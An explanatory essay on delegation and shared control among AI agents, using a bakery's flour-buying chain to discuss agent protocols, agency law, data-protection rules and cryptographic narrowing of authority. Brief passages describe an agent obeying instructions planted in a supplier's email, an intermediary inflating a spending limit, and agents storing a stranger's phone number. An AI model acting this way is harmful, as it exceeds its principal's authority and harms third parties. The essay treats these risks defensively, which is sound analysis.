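# Delegation and Shared Control Among AI Agents: What Should Be Allowed, and What It Does to Third Parties

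## Who delegates to whom, and who else is affected

Delegation among AI agents means that one AI system hands part of its work, along with some power to act, to another. An agent here is an AI system that takes actions for someone, such as sending messages, buying goods or running code. The agent that receives a job often passes pieces of it on to other agents in the same system or to agents that other companies run. Several people or companies may also share control of one agent. These arrangements resemble those in ordinary business, where firms employ staff and staff hire contractors, but they run much faster, and often nobody watches the individual steps.

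Suppose a bakery owner tells her purchasing agent to arrange 400 kilograms of bread flour a week, for at most $400, delivered before six on Monday mornings. The agent can read the bakery's past orders and holds a credential for its bank account. It has no mill on file that delivers so early, so it engages a sourcing agent from a second firm, which keeps track of mills and wholesalers. The sourcing agent finds a flour supplier with a suitable delivery round and engages a negotiating agent from a third firm to settle the price and delivery time. The negotiating agent gets the deal, and to make room, the supplier moves a rival bakery to the afternoon. The rival had the early Monday slot by habit, without a contract. While looking for someone at the supplier who could approve a discount, the negotiating agent also found an employee's private mobile number on a local football club's page and stored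 it.

The owner is the *principal*, the person or body on whose behalf an agent acts and whose instructions it follows. She gave the purchasing agent a task and some *authority*, which means permission to act, as distinct from the technical ability to act. The bank credential would let the agent buy an oven, but her instructions don't permit it. *Delegation* is giving another party a task together with some authority to carry it out. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) likewise treat splitting a job into pieces as only part of delegation, which also assigns responsibility and authority and so raises the question of who answers for the outcome. A *delegation chain* is the sequence of parties through which authority passes, from the first principal to the agent that finally acts. The bakery's chain runs from the owner through the purchasing and sourcing agents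 to the negotiating agent. A *third party* is anyone affected by an agent's action who is not a principal in the chain that produced it. The rival baker and the employee are third parties. Strictly speaking, so is the flour supplier, although it did agree to something.

Other writers use "principal" differently. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, counts Anthropic itself, the "operators" who build products on its models, and the end users as principals. If the sourcing agent runs on such a model, the sourcing firm is its operator and so one of its principals, and the agent follows that firm's standing instructions as well as the bakery's request. The firm might prefer mills that pay it a commission. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, extend the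 term to an AI system that supervises other AI systems. On the definition above, the purchasing agent is still an agent however many others it supervises, because the flour and the money belong to the owner.

Parts of this story already happen. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes agents that negotiate supplier contracts and process purchases, at companies still working out how much authority to give them. Exame's *Duas IAs podem fechar um acordo sozinhas?* (2026) recounts Project Deal, an Anthropic experiment in which 69 employees each received an agent that had their prices and preferences for things they wanted to buy and sell. The agents advertised, haggled and closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000, and no person stepped in. When Anthropic assigned models at random, agents running on Claude Opus closed about two more deals on average than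 agents running on the less capable Claude Haiku, and the people they represented did not always notice the difference in results. The experiment is evidence that agents can close deals with each other, but it was a market among colleagues with one agent per person, so it tells us little about chains across three firms. Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) is more sceptical. It presents a demonstration in which a consumer's agents consult agents representing businesses, but it describes letting such agents complete purchases as impractical for now, because people do not trust them to negotiate binding prices.

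### How such chains work today

Inside one company's system, the usual pattern is *orchestration*, in which one agent, the orchestrator or supervisor, splits a task, gives the pieces to other agents and assembles their outputs. Rauba and colleagues describe each sub-agent as working from its own limited stretch of text and returning an output, so it has information that the supervisor lacks. This is harmless while all the agents report truthfully and want the same thing. If their goals diverge, the result can differ from what the supervisor wanted, a gap that economists call agency loss. A sub-agent may also be given the job of finding and assigning further agents, which Tomašev and colleagues describe as "delegating the act of delegation itself".

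An agent needs tools to affect anything outside its own text, and the common standard for connecting agents to applications is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The purchasing agent could use it to read the order book and reach the bank. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits, four times the figure at the start of the year. The July 2026 revision, which the Model Context Protocol (2026) project describes as its largest since launch, brings authorization closer to OAuth, which lets a person give a program access to an account through a revocable token without sharing her password. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, points out that agents keep working across several systems long after the user's first interaction, which makes renewable credentials more important. The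 purchasing agent may still be placing orders in March with a credential that the bakery owner approved in January and has since forgotten.

Work passes between agents of different firms through a second standard, the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A). Google launched it in April 2025, and according to Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, more than 150 organisations now support it. He gives the division of labour in a sentence: MCP covers how an agent uses a tool, and A2A covers how one agent delegates work to another. Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, breaks an exchange into roughly five steps, which in the bakery's case would go like this:

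1. The purchasing agent fetches the sourcing agent's "Agent Card", a machine-readable file that usually sits at a fixed web address.
2. It reads there which tasks the sourcing agent offers and how a caller must prove its identity.
3. It authenticates and sends a message: 400 kilograms a week, before six on Mondays.
4. The sourcing agent opens a task with its own identifier. If it needs more information or a further credential, the task pauses until the purchasing agent supplies it.
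5. The result comes back as a document or a block of data, here perhaps a draft supply contract.

When the task pauses in step 4, the request goes to the client, which here is itself an agent. Whether the owner hears of it depends on how someone set up her purchasing agent. Authentication establishes who is calling, but it doesn't settle how much of the owner's authority the caller may pass along.

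A2A also treats the remote agent as opaque. The client gets a card, a task number and a result, but does not see the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. So the purchasing agent may never learn that the sourcing agent brought in a negotiator from a third firm. Tomašev and colleagues point out that in a chain from A to B to C, B may not want to reveal its supplier C to its client A, and unless A has its own contract with C, there may be no agreed way for A to monitor C's work. Agents further down the chain may also not know whom they are working for. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rules for its models' behaviour, a model that a developer reaches through the programming interface cannot know whether there is an end user other than the developer. The negotiating agent could finish its job without any sign that a bakery was involved, and the rival baker learns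 only that her flour now comes after lunch.

### One or many people, one or many systems

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) sort these arrangements by the number of human stakeholders who delegate and the number of AI systems they delegate to, always listing the number of humans first. They proposed this some years before any of the protocols existed.

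| Name | Who delegates to what | In the bakery |
|---|---|---|
| Single/single | One human stakeholder, one AI system | The owner and her purchasing agent |
| Single/multi | One stakeholder, several systems | The owner's purchasing agent splits the job among other agents of hers |
| Multi/single | Several stakeholders, one system | The owner and a co-owner share one purchasing agent |
| Multi/multi | Several stakeholders, several systems | The full story, with three firms' agents |

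An institution can count as a single stakeholder if it is organised and united enough for an AI system to treat it as one person. When an institution meets that condition is an open research question.

Most safety research up to 2020 concentrated on the first row, making one system do what one person wants. Critch and Krueger call this the first and simplest prerequisite, but they argue that the first row does not last. Once a powerful system serves one party well, outsiders want a share in controlling it, and its creators may disagree over how to use it. The creators also have reason to sell copies, and other research groups have reason to build their own. Many parties are then running many systems, although the original was tested only in isolation, and errors come from interactions that nobody's development process covered. Their example is the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010,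 which they attribute to competing parties' use of automated trading systems.

The same thing can happen on one street. The company that sells the purchasing agent has a strong incentive to sell it to the rival bakery too. Even if each copy serves its owner faultlessly, the two will bid against each other for the only early Monday slot, faster than either baker can follow. More testing of one copy with one baker would not reveal the outcome.

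Critch and Krueger were writing about human extinction, and they gave historical analogies on both sides. People might coordinate well enough by ordinary political means, as they did under the Montreal Protocol, which banned ozone-destroying chemicals 14 years after the damage was discovered. Critch and Krueger decline to predict whether this will happen and conclude only that it is wise to prepare. Critch was blunter in a later overview of research areas, where he attributed about half his motivation for writing it to a concern that progress on single/single problems is inadequate for existential safety. The step from "each system works for its user" to "the whole works" is logically invalid at any scale, but only evidence can show how often it fails in practice and how badly.

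The table counts only the people who delegate. The rival baker in the original story and the supplier's employee delegated nothing, so they appear in none of its four rows. Critch's definition of alignment, getting an AI system to do (or try to do) what a person or institution wants, has the same limit. Every agent in the chain could meet that definition while the employee's number stayed on file.

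### Four senses of "allowed"

Arrangements like the bakery's raise three questions. Which structures of delegation and shared control should be allowed? Can they be kept under control by limiting the number of steps or agents, or by restricting the kind of arrangement (for example, no spending by an agent that also reads strangers' messages)? And how do they affect people who gave no instructions and made no agreement? Answering one question may not help answer another. A rule limiting chains to two agents would have excluded the negotiating agent and given the owner a better idea of who was acting for her, but the sourcing agent could have stored the phone number just as easily.

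"Allowed" can mean that the principal permits something, that the software permits it, that the law permits it, or that it is morally acceptable. Tomašev and colleagues make a related distinction when they list operational, ethical and legal boundaries among the constraints on a delegated task.

Suppose the supplier's confirmation email tells buyers' agents to prepay a full year to keep the slot. The bank credential would let the agent make the payment, but the owner hasn't authorized it. OpenAI builds this distinction into its rules. Instructions from the company, the developer and the user rank in that order, and quoted text and tool output have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it. Security researchers call an agent that obeys the email a confused deputy, meaning a program with valid credentials that an outsider tricks into misusing them. An agent can also have the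 owner's permission but lack technical access, as when the owner approves the first $400 payment and the bank's system refuses it because the payee is new.

The owner never mentioned phone numbers, and any program could read the football club's page. But in the European Union, the firms involved would need a lawful basis under data-protection rules to keep the phone number, and the owner's consent would not provide one because the number is not hers. Moving the rival's delivery is probably lawful nearly everywhere because there is no contract to break, and the owner would be delighted. If the negotiating agent had learned that the rival bakes the morning bread for a nursing home, some people would say it should have asked for a Tuesday delivery. Others would say that this is the supplier's business, or the rival's own fault for not signing a contract.

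An act can also be morally permissible even though the principal has forbidden it. Say the owner has told her agents never to contact competitors, and the negotiating agent learns that a batch of flour already in a rival's storeroom is contaminated. Warning the rival would break her instruction, but it is hard to see who else could object.

Of the four, only the software's permission can physically stop an agent. In the design Cognizant describes, a conventional program sits between buyer and seller, and no language model chooses the numbers. The buyer's side submits a private ceiling and the seller's side a private floor. The program takes the lower of the ceiling and the catalogue price, checks that the floor does not exceed it, and sets the price halfway between the two. With the owner's ceiling at $400, a catalogue price of $430 and a floor of $350, the flour costs $375, and the buyer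 must approve before any money moves. The negotiating agent cannot spend more than $400, however persuasive or gullible it is. The same program would have let the delivery slot and the phone number through, because it checks only prices.

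## Delegation, sub-delegation and sub-contracting

When the purchasing agent engages the sourcing agent, it hands over the task of finding a mill that delivers before six. It may also hand over authority, such as permission to accept a price for the bakery. Whoever takes on the work normally takes on a duty to do it well, and somebody has a duty to answer for it if the flour arrives late or mouldy. The task, the authority and the two duties can pass separately. If the purchasing agent asks only for a list of mills, the sourcing agent gets the task and the duty to do it well, but no authority to buy flour.

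The duty to answer for a task is unusual because a party that passes it on also keeps it. If A delegates to B and B delegates to C, Tomašev and colleagues treat B as accountable to A for everything B took on, including C's part. B can claim against C under their own contract, but it cannot make A pursue C instead. The bakery owner with mouldy flour would then have a firm to complain to, even if she had never heard of the firm at the end of the chain.

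Lawyers use "delegation" for passing on both duties and power. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026), a design for controlling what AI agents can access, starts from contract law, where a delegator assigns a duty, a delegate has to perform it, and an obligee has a right to the performance. If the sourcing firm has promised the owner a mill and gives the search to someone else, the owner remains the obligee. Agency law, which covers people who act in another's name, is mainly about power, such as whether the negotiating agent's "yes" to the mill commits the bakery.

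### What an agent can do and what it may do

A human buyer with the bakery's bank card doesn't buy everything the card would pay for, because she has to follow office rules and explain her purchases. In software, ability and permission are separate only where someone has built in a check. Bucci and Lu, in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, warn that without such checks capability and authority "collapse", and systems act to the limit of their capability. Part of the problem is the credential itself. The owner meant to authorize only flour purchases, of at most $400 a week, from a mill she would be comfortable dealing with, but the bank's token records only that the holder can make payments.

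A more detailed token could record the $400 and the word "flour", but it couldn't settle everything the owner left open. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, describes a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't name the platform or the customers, so the agent has to use discretion. Under American agency law, a human agent must interpret such instructions reasonably and must sometimes ask for clarification. Kolt expects AI agents to need similar rules, and mentions that they could be trained to be uncertain about what their principal wants, so that they ask more often.

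Bucci and Lu argue that whoever grants authority to an automated system has to spell out the limits of that authority, because such systems do not resolve ambiguity as a human delegate would. That reason is dated, since current agents routinely interpret loose instructions, and Bucci and Lu themselves note that agents built on language models choose their approach as they go. The advice is still sound, because an agent can misinterpret its instructions or let a persuasive supplier interpret them for it.

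They also separate advising from acting. They say an agent exercises authority when it commits resources or changes a record, but not when it only analyses or recommends. The sourcing agent's list of five mills counts as advice, but it can still determine where the owner's money goes if it leaves out the cheapest mill and nobody looks for others.

### Tasks that someone can check

Some tasks are poor candidates for delegation even with the owner's full permission. Tomašev and colleagues list eleven task characteristics that affect how to delegate, including cost, duration and how much private background the other party would need. Three recur throughout their framework: criticality (how much harm a failure would do), verifiability (how easily someone can confirm the result) and reversibility (how far anyone can undo the effects).

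Asking forty mills for a quote does well on all of these. Little depends on any one reply, anyone can count the replies, and the bakery can ignore them. Prepaying for a year of flour is just as easy to check, because the payment appears on the bank statement, but the bakery may not get the money back. Tomašev and colleagues would give agents standing permissions for routine, reversible work. For critical work, they would grant access only when the task needs it and revoke it when the task ends, with a person's approval where appropriate.

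They add a rule, "contract-first decomposition", that a delegator hands over a piece of work only if someone can check the result precisely. If the result is too subjective, costly or complex to check, the delegator keeps splitting the work until every part matches an available check, such as an automated software test. Much of the flour order can be split this way. A program can confirm that the mill holds a food-safety certificate, that its delivery round includes the street before six, and that the price is at most $400.

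Now suppose the task is to get the lowest price the mill would accept, and the negotiating agent comes back with $375. To check that result, the purchasing agent would have to know the mill's true minimum, which the mill has good reason to hide. So it splits the task into parts it can check, telling the negotiator to approach three mills, make at least two counter-offers and stay under $400. But a lazy or clumsy negotiator can pass all of these checks with two weak counter-offers, and splitting the task further only adds more checks with the same weakness. The purchasing agent can either do the negotiating itself or replace "the lowest price" with "$400 or less", a different request but one it can check.

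Tomašev and colleagues accept that some work cannot be checked precisely. For matters of taste, they bring back a person to state preferences and give feedback. For disputed results, they propose that the party doing the work deposit money beforehand, which it can lose if the delegator objects in time and a panel agrees. This could work for flour that bakes badly, but not for the missed discount, because the owner never learns about it and so cannot object.

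When nobody can observe effort, economists usually recommend paying for results. Rauba and colleagues illustrate this with a gold mine whose owner cannot see how hard the miner works. The miner finds either $500 or $2,000 worth of gold, and hard work raises the chance of the larger find from one third to two thirds. A miner on a fixed wage slacks off. A $100 bonus for the larger find makes hard work worthwhile for him and raises the mine's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433. The bakery owner could likewise pay the negotiating firm a share of whatever it saves below $400. The firm presumably cares about money, but Kolt points out that the AI agent negotiating for it may not. He adds that agents often fail because they lack competence, which a bonus doesn't fix.

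Splitting work can also hide its purpose. Tomašev and colleagues warn that someone with an illicit aim can break it into harmless-looking pieces, so that no agent sees what its piece is for. The same thing can happen without bad intent. One agent asks the mill which bakeries it serves early on Mondays, another asks which of them have contracts, and a third requests the delivery slot of the one that doesn't. Each piece passes its check, but no agent has considered whether to push a neighbour out of her delivery time.

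### Four ways of getting help

The purchasing agent, having no suitable mill on file, could get help in any of these ways:

| Arrangement | In the bakery | What the new party may do in the owner's name |
|---|---|---|
| Using a tool | The agent queries a price-comparison service | Nothing. It returns data and the agent decides |
| Appointing a sub-agent | The sourcing agent accepts a mill's offer for the bakery | Whatever authority the purchasing agent validly passed on |
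| Sub-contracting for a result | The sourcing firm buys flour itself and resells it to the bakery | Nothing. It signs and pays in its own name |
| Starting a copy of oneself | A second instance of the purchasing agent contacts more mills | Only what the owner's permission covers, though it may be able to do everything the original can |

An agent that can commit the bakery to a purchase, and has permission to do so, is a sub-agent even if programmers call it a "tool". Forkast describes how Google's Agent Development Kit lets one agent call another as if it were a software tool, while OpenAI's Agents SDK lets an agent hand a task or a whole conversation to another. An agent labelled a tool in the code may have its own email account and the power to accept offers.

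The difference between a sub-agent and a contractor matters most when somebody makes money on the side. *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), taken from the American Law Institute's influential summary of American agency law, defines a sub-agent as someone an agent appoints to perform functions the agent had agreed to perform for its principal. The appointing agent is responsible to the principal for the sub-agent's conduct. The sub-agent is an agent of both, so it owes loyalty to the owner as well as to whoever hired it. If the sourcing firm is the owner's sub-agent and secretly takes a commission from the mill, it breaches that duty. If it is a contractor selling flour on its own account, it can buy at $350, sell to her at $400 and keep the difference, and she has no complaint as long as the flour is good.

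The messages between the agents may look the same in both cases. According to commentary in the Restatement that Kolt quotes, it is sometimes unclear whether someone is an agent, a sub-agent or merely a provider of services, and the same party can change roles during one transaction. For example, the sourcing agent may start by selling the bakery a list of mills. If the purchasing agent then replies "take the second one", the sourcing agent becomes a buyer for the bakery, perhaps without either firm noticing.

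An employee who is behind with her work can't duplicate herself, but researchers whom Kolt quotes note that an agent could call copies of itself through a programming interface. In some respects this is the safest kind of help, because the copy has the same skills as the original and brings in no new firm with its own interests. But the owner approved one buyer with $400 a week, and if two copies each applied that limit separately, they could spend $800. The copy may also lack the conversation in which the owner refused to prepay. If it inherits every credential, it has what Ibrahim and Li call full delegation, which amounts to impersonating the person who granted it. They also describe conditional forms, including delegation that expires and delegation that the recipient cannot pass on.

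### The rule against delegating further

Agency law has long started from that last form, with the maxim *delegatus non potest delegare* (a delegate cannot delegate). Under section 3.15 of the Restatement, an agent may appoint a sub-agent only if it has actual or apparent authority to do so. As the American Law Institute defines the terms, an agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, based on what the principal has conveyed to it, that the principal wants it to act. It has apparent authority when an outsider reasonably believes it is authorized because of something the principal said or did.

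Kolt draws two exceptions from the commentary on section 3.15. An agent may appoint a sub-agent if something the principal has conveyed, such as "Get whatever help you need", gives it reason to believe that she consents. It may also do so in an emergency or other unforeseen circumstances, if it cannot feasibly reach the principal and has to act to protect her interests. For example, if the mill's van broke down on Sunday night while the owner was on a flight without internet, the purchasing agent could defend hiring a courier to fetch Monday's flour, but it could not defend doing so on an ordinary afternoon when it could quickly message her.

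Neither exception transfers neatly to AI. Kolt notes that it is difficult and controversial to determine what an AI agent "believes", though a court could ask what a sensible buyer would have concluded from the owner's words. A more basic obstacle is that only persons and other bodies with legal capacity can be agents under the Restatement, so the legal parties to the bakery's chain are the owner and the firms. If the sourcing firm acts for her, it needs authority before it brings in the negotiating firm. The rule applies to her own purchasing software at most by analogy. Kolt thinks lawmakers might be able to adapt it, but leaves open whether AI agents should be able to appoint humans, and whether an AI sub-agent should report only to the agent that appointed it or also to the person at the top.

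The reason for the old rule helps to decide how far it should extend to AI agents. In *Eldridge v. Holway*, an Illinois case of 1857, the court observed that an agent's work includes many acts "of an indifferent nature", which one person can do as well as another. The rule applies only where a substitute might neglect or injure the principal's interest. Sending the forty requests for a quote is indifferent in this sense, but choosing the mill is not, because a careless choice leaves the bakery without flour.

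California turned similar ideas into a closed list. According to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 2349*, an agent may delegate only if the act is purely mechanical, if the agent cannot lawfully perform it but the sub-agent can, if local usage allows it, or if the principal specially authorises it. The principal can forbid delegation even in these cases. Justia's *2005 California Civil Code Sections 2349-2351* (2005) adds that if an agent delegates without authority, the sub-agent becomes the agent's own agent and has no connection with the principal.

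UNIDROIT (2016), an intergovernmental body that drafts model rules for commercial law, is more permissive in its principles for international contracts. They give an agent implied authority to appoint a sub-agent for acts it cannot reasonably be expected to perform itself. *Ch.2 Formation and authority of agents, s.2*, a commentary on the article, reports that in most countries, by contrast, an agent may not delegate by default, because the relationship rests on confidence. UNIDROIT's rules cover only dealings with outsiders, so the appointment could bind the bakery to the mill while the owner still has a grievance against whoever made it without asking her.

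The two approaches treat hiring the negotiator differently. Under California's rule, haggling is hardly mechanical, and it is doubtful that in 2026 any settled usage covers agents hiring other firms' agents to do it. Under UNIDROIT's test, the answer depends on what the hiring agent could have done itself. An AI agent that can contact forty mills and haggle with each has less reason to hire a negotiator than a human buyer who has to call them one at a time. As agents become more capable, the test should therefore give them less authority to hire others, at least for work that needs only skill and time.

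### Written permission under Article 28

European data-protection law has a much more explicit rule for the same problem. Suppose the purchasing agent gives the negotiating firm the name and mobile number of the night baker who unlocks the door for deliveries. The bakery is the "controller", which decides why and how to use the data, and a firm that handles the data on the bakery's behalf is a "processor". Article 28 of the EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) forbids a processor to engage another processor without the controller's prior written authorisation. The authorisation may be specific, naming the negotiating firm, or general. If it is general, the processor must tell the controller before adding or replacing a processor, so that the controller can object. The British version has the same wording.

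A contract must then put the same data-protection obligations on the new processor, and the original processor stays fully liable to the controller if the new one fails to meet them. The duties therefore pass down the chain in full, even where each firm passes on less authority than it holds. Unlike the Restatement, Article 28 has no exception for emergencies, and silence doesn't count as authorisation. But it applies only to personal data. If the night baker's number stays out of the messages, Article 28 doesn't limit how many negotiators the sourcing firm can bring in.

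The owner also needs time to use her right to object. A sourcing agent could find, hire and brief a negotiating agent in a few seconds, before the owner had read the notice in her inbox. To give her time to object, the sourcing firm would have to announce its likely helpers beforehand or make its agent wait.

### Does consent to an agent cover its helpers?

A firm that sells purchasing agents might reply that the owner has already agreed to all of this:

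1. The owner agreed that her agent should arrange the flour.
2. Someone who agrees to a task agrees to the ordinary means of doing it.
3. Engaging helpers is an ordinary means of arranging flour.
4. So the owner agreed to the helpers.

She did agree that the agent should arrange the flour, and there is good legal support for treating agreement to a task as agreement to the ordinary means of doing it. The Restatement extends an agent's authority to acts that are necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. Singapore Law Watch similarly explains implied authority as unstated consent inferred from the parties' conduct and the circumstances. Without a principle like this, the owner would have to approve every email.

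Whether using helpers is an ordinary means for an agent to do its job depends on what the owner could be expected to know. Businesses have used brokers for centuries, but an owner who set up a purchasing agent may have pictured one program working through her order book. If she has never heard that software firms commonly use helpers, their practice is little evidence of what she accepted. The vendor could remove the doubt with one plain sentence at set-up saying whether the agent may use them.

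The argument goes wrong in its conclusion, because "the helpers" can mean helpers in general or the particular firms that the agents hired. Suppose the sourcing agent hires a negotiating firm that opened last week and also negotiates for the rival bakery. The owner could not have foreseen this, and neither could her purchasing agent, which sees nothing beyond the sourcing agent.

That alone doesn't defeat her consent, because people can consent to a description. A hotel guest agrees that someone will clean the room without knowing who, and nobody has wronged him if the cleaner started that morning. The owner might likewise not mind the negotiating firm's age. But she would certainly have refused had she known about its other client. Under the Restatement, an agent must not assist its principal's competitors unless the principal consents, and the consent is valid only if the agent has disclosed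 the material facts that it knows or should know. Nobody disclosed anything to the owner, so implied consent cannot cover the conflict.

The inference also gets weaker with each step down the chain. The purchasing agent can interpret the owner's words. The sourcing agent has only a message from another agent, and it can't tell from "find a mill by Friday" whether a bakery owner would accept a third firm. The purchasing agent could add "use whoever you need" only if the owner gave it that power. Tomašev and colleagues treat this power as a separate "meta-permission", since an agent may be good at a job but a poor judge of who else can be trusted with it. They suggest that such an agent consult an outside verifier before passing on any permissions.

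Asking the owner every time has drawbacks. Kolt acknowledges that requests for clarification burden the principal and can undermine the point of delegating. Tomašev and colleagues expect people who receive too many requests to start approving them by habit, without meaningful consent. Agreeing beforehand on a description of acceptable firms avoids most of these problems. The owner could permit "established firms that don't work for another bakery in town", and the agents would come back to her only when no candidate fits or they can't tell whether one does.

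For long chains, Tomašev and colleagues propose a "liability firebreak", a point at which an agent must either take on full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and get fresh authority from the human principal. The owner may well be content with the first option if the worst that can happen is a bad price. That option protects her less when the negotiator also works for her rival, because compensation would not undo what the rival has learned about her price ceiling. In that case, the purchasing agent should stop and ask her.

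## Passing on less authority than one holds

Suppose the owner does agree to helpers. The purchasing agent can read the order book, accept offers and pay, but the sourcing agent needs only part of that authority to find a mill. *Scope* is the set of resources and actions that a grant of authority covers, and *attenuation* means passing on a narrower scope than one holds. An agent that never received access to the bank account cannot use its grant to empty the account, even if an email persuades it to try.

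A head chef who gives a junior cook $50 for the market and keeps the company card attenuates authority without thinking about it. When one program delegates to another, someone has to write down a rule limiting the authority passed on, and the rule has to work even when an intermediary tries to pass on more than it has.

### Combining two certificates

Computer scientists had such a rule by 1999. Ellison, Frantz and colleagues (1999), in *SPKI Certificate Theory*, describe a digital certificate, a signed electronic document, that gives a permission to whoever holds a particular cryptographic key. It has five fields that matter here: the issuer, the subject who receives the permission, a yes or no on whether the subject may delegate further, the permission itself, and the dates between which it is valid. Here are two such certificates for the bakery's account at a wholesaler, and what they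 amount to together:

| | From the owner | From the purchasing agent | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Owner | Purchasing agent | Owner |
| Subject | Purchasing agent | Sourcing agent | Sourcing agent |
| May delegate further | Yes | No | No |
| Permission | Order flour and yeast | Order flour and sugar | Order flour |
| Valid | 1 January to 31 March | 1 March to 30 June | 1 to 31 March |

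Two certificates combine only if the subject of the first is the issuer of the second and the first permits further delegation. The result contains the intersection of the permissions and the intersection of the dates. In symbols, with I for issuer, S for subject, D for delegation, A for the permission and V for the dates:

"SPKI Certificate Theory" (RFC 2693) gives a rule for combining two certificates when one agent passes on authority it received from another. Suppose agent A issues a certificate to agent B, and B issues one to agent C. If A's certificate allows B to delegate, the two certificates together have the effect of a single certificate from A to C. This combined certificate grants only the permissions that appear in both, and only for the time when both are valid. C may delegate further only if B's certificate allows it. B can therefore pass on less authority than A granted it,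 but not more.

The combined certificate has the same effect as one the owner signed directly for the sourcing agent. The purchasing agent wrote "sugar" on its certificate, but this has no effect because it never had permission to order sugar. If the two permissions had nothing in common, or their dates did not overlap, the sourcing agent could order nothing.

Nobody has to supervise what the intermediate parties sign, because a certificate can't pass on more authority than its issuer holds. SPKI includes a wildcard that matches any permission, and a purchasing agent could put it on every certificate it issues. The sourcing agent would then be allowed to order flour and yeast, which is more than it needs but no more than the purchasing agent was allowed. The wholesaler checks the chain of certificates. It keeps its own list of keys that may order on the bakery's account and rejects any chain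 that starts from a key outside the list.

### Four sets for an agent's scope

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, updates the rule for AI agents by splitting the permission into parts. A scope consists of a set of resources R, a set of action types A, a set of data classes D, and a set X of combinations of actions that nobody may carry out within one session. When authority passes down a step, a trusted program combines the delegator's scope with the standard scope for the recipient's role:

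S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

The last set grows because it contains prohibitions. If the owner forbids one combination and the sourcing firm forbids another, the union of their lists keeps both rules, while the intersection would be empty.

Say the bakery owner starts with four resources (bank account, order book, supplier mailbox, staff rota), six actions (read, message, accept an offer, cancel an order, change a payee's details, pay) and three classes of data (public, business, personal). Her authority then passes down like this:

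1. **Owner to purchasing agent.** The role for purchasing leaves out the staff rota and personal data. It also forbids changing a payee's details and paying in the same session, since a fraudster could use the pair to redirect money.
2. **Purchasing agent to sourcing agent.** The sourcing firm's standard role lists the staff rota, which some of its clients share. The resources become {bank account, order book, supplier mailbox} ∩ {order book, supplier mailbox, staff rota} = {order book, supplier mailbox}. The rota doesn't come back, because the purchasing agent no longer had it. The role also drops paying and changing payees, and forbids cancelling an order and accepting an offer in one session.
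3. **Sourcing agent to negotiating agent.** The negotiator's role asks for {supplier mailbox, bank account} and {read, message, accept, pay}. It gets the mailbox and the first three actions.

| | Resources | Actions | Data | Forbidden pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Bank account, order book, supplier mailbox, staff rota | Read, message, accept, cancel, change payee, pay | Public, business, personal | None |
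| Purchasing agent | Bank account, order book, supplier mailbox | All six | Public, business | Change payee + pay |
| Sourcing agent | Order book, supplier mailbox | Read, message, accept, cancel | Public, business | Change payee + pay; cancel + accept |
| Negotiating agent | Supplier mailbox | Read, message, accept | Public, business | The same two |

Both pairs stay on the negotiating agent's list although it can no longer pay or cancel. They are harmless there.

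The sets are only as precise as the labels in them. "Accept" covers both a week's flour and a ten-year contract, so a careful designer would split it into narrower permissions. The firms also have to use the same labels. If the bakery writes "supplier mailbox" and the sourcing firm writes "vendor email" for the same thing, a simple program finds no overlap and the agent can't work. Ibrahim and Li point out that narrowing a scope requires ordering scopes by meaning, and that this ordering differs between fields. For example, someone has to decide whether permission to amend a purchase is narrower than permission to make one.

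### Why reach never grows down the chain

Muruaga proves that when one agent appoints another, the new agent can reach only resources that the first could also reach. Each resource has a weight between 0 and 1 for how much damage its misuse could do, and each agent has a ceiling on the total weight it may use up. An agent can reach a resource if the resource is in its scope and the resource's weight is no more than what remains of the agent's ceiling.

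The new agent's resources come from an intersection with its appointer's, so the appointer has all of them too. The new agent's ceiling is no higher than the appointer's, and everything already used counts against it, so it has at most as much left. Any weight that fits within what the new agent has left therefore also fits within what the appointer has left. A resource that passes both tests for the new agent must then pass them for its appointer, and the same argument applies at every further step.

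The count has to be inherited, because otherwise an agent could get around its own limit by appointing a helper. Suppose the supplier mailbox has a weight of 0.4, and the purchasing agent has used 0.7 of a ceiling of 1. It has 0.3 left and can no longer use the mailbox. If it appoints a sourcing agent with a ceiling of 0.8, that agent inherits the 0.7 and has 0.1 left, so it can't use the mailbox either. If the sourcing agent's count started at zero, it would have 0.8 left and could use the mailbox.

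The theorem also depends on trusted enforcement outside the model. Muruaga assumes that an attacker may take over an agent completely but can't compromise the program that checks its requests, the keys that sign the scopes, or the records. An instruction in the agent's prompt, such as "only contact mills", isn't enough because the model might ignore it. In the bakery's chain, it isn't obvious who would run the checking program. The wholesaler can guard its own account and the bank its own payments, but no single gateway monitors the traffic of all three firms.

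Firms sometimes get around this by sharing a secret key that each can use to mark a message as genuine. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) reports an experiment showing the weakness of this design. A valid mark proves that someone with the key produced the message, but not that the authority in it is still what the first party granted. The sourcing agent could change "at most $400" to "at most $4,000" and mark the message again, and the negotiating agent would accept it. Signed statements from each party in the chain would expose the change. So would a *macaroon*, a token whose holder can add restrictions but not remove earlier ones.

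The theorem guarantees that reach never grows, but Muruaga acknowledges that it may stay the same. It will stay the same if every role lists everything, so someone still has to choose a sensible scope at each step. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) observe that this choice may depend on a language model, even in systems where cryptography rules out any widening. If the model chooses badly, the sourcing agent can get all of the purchasing agent's authority even though the theorem holds.

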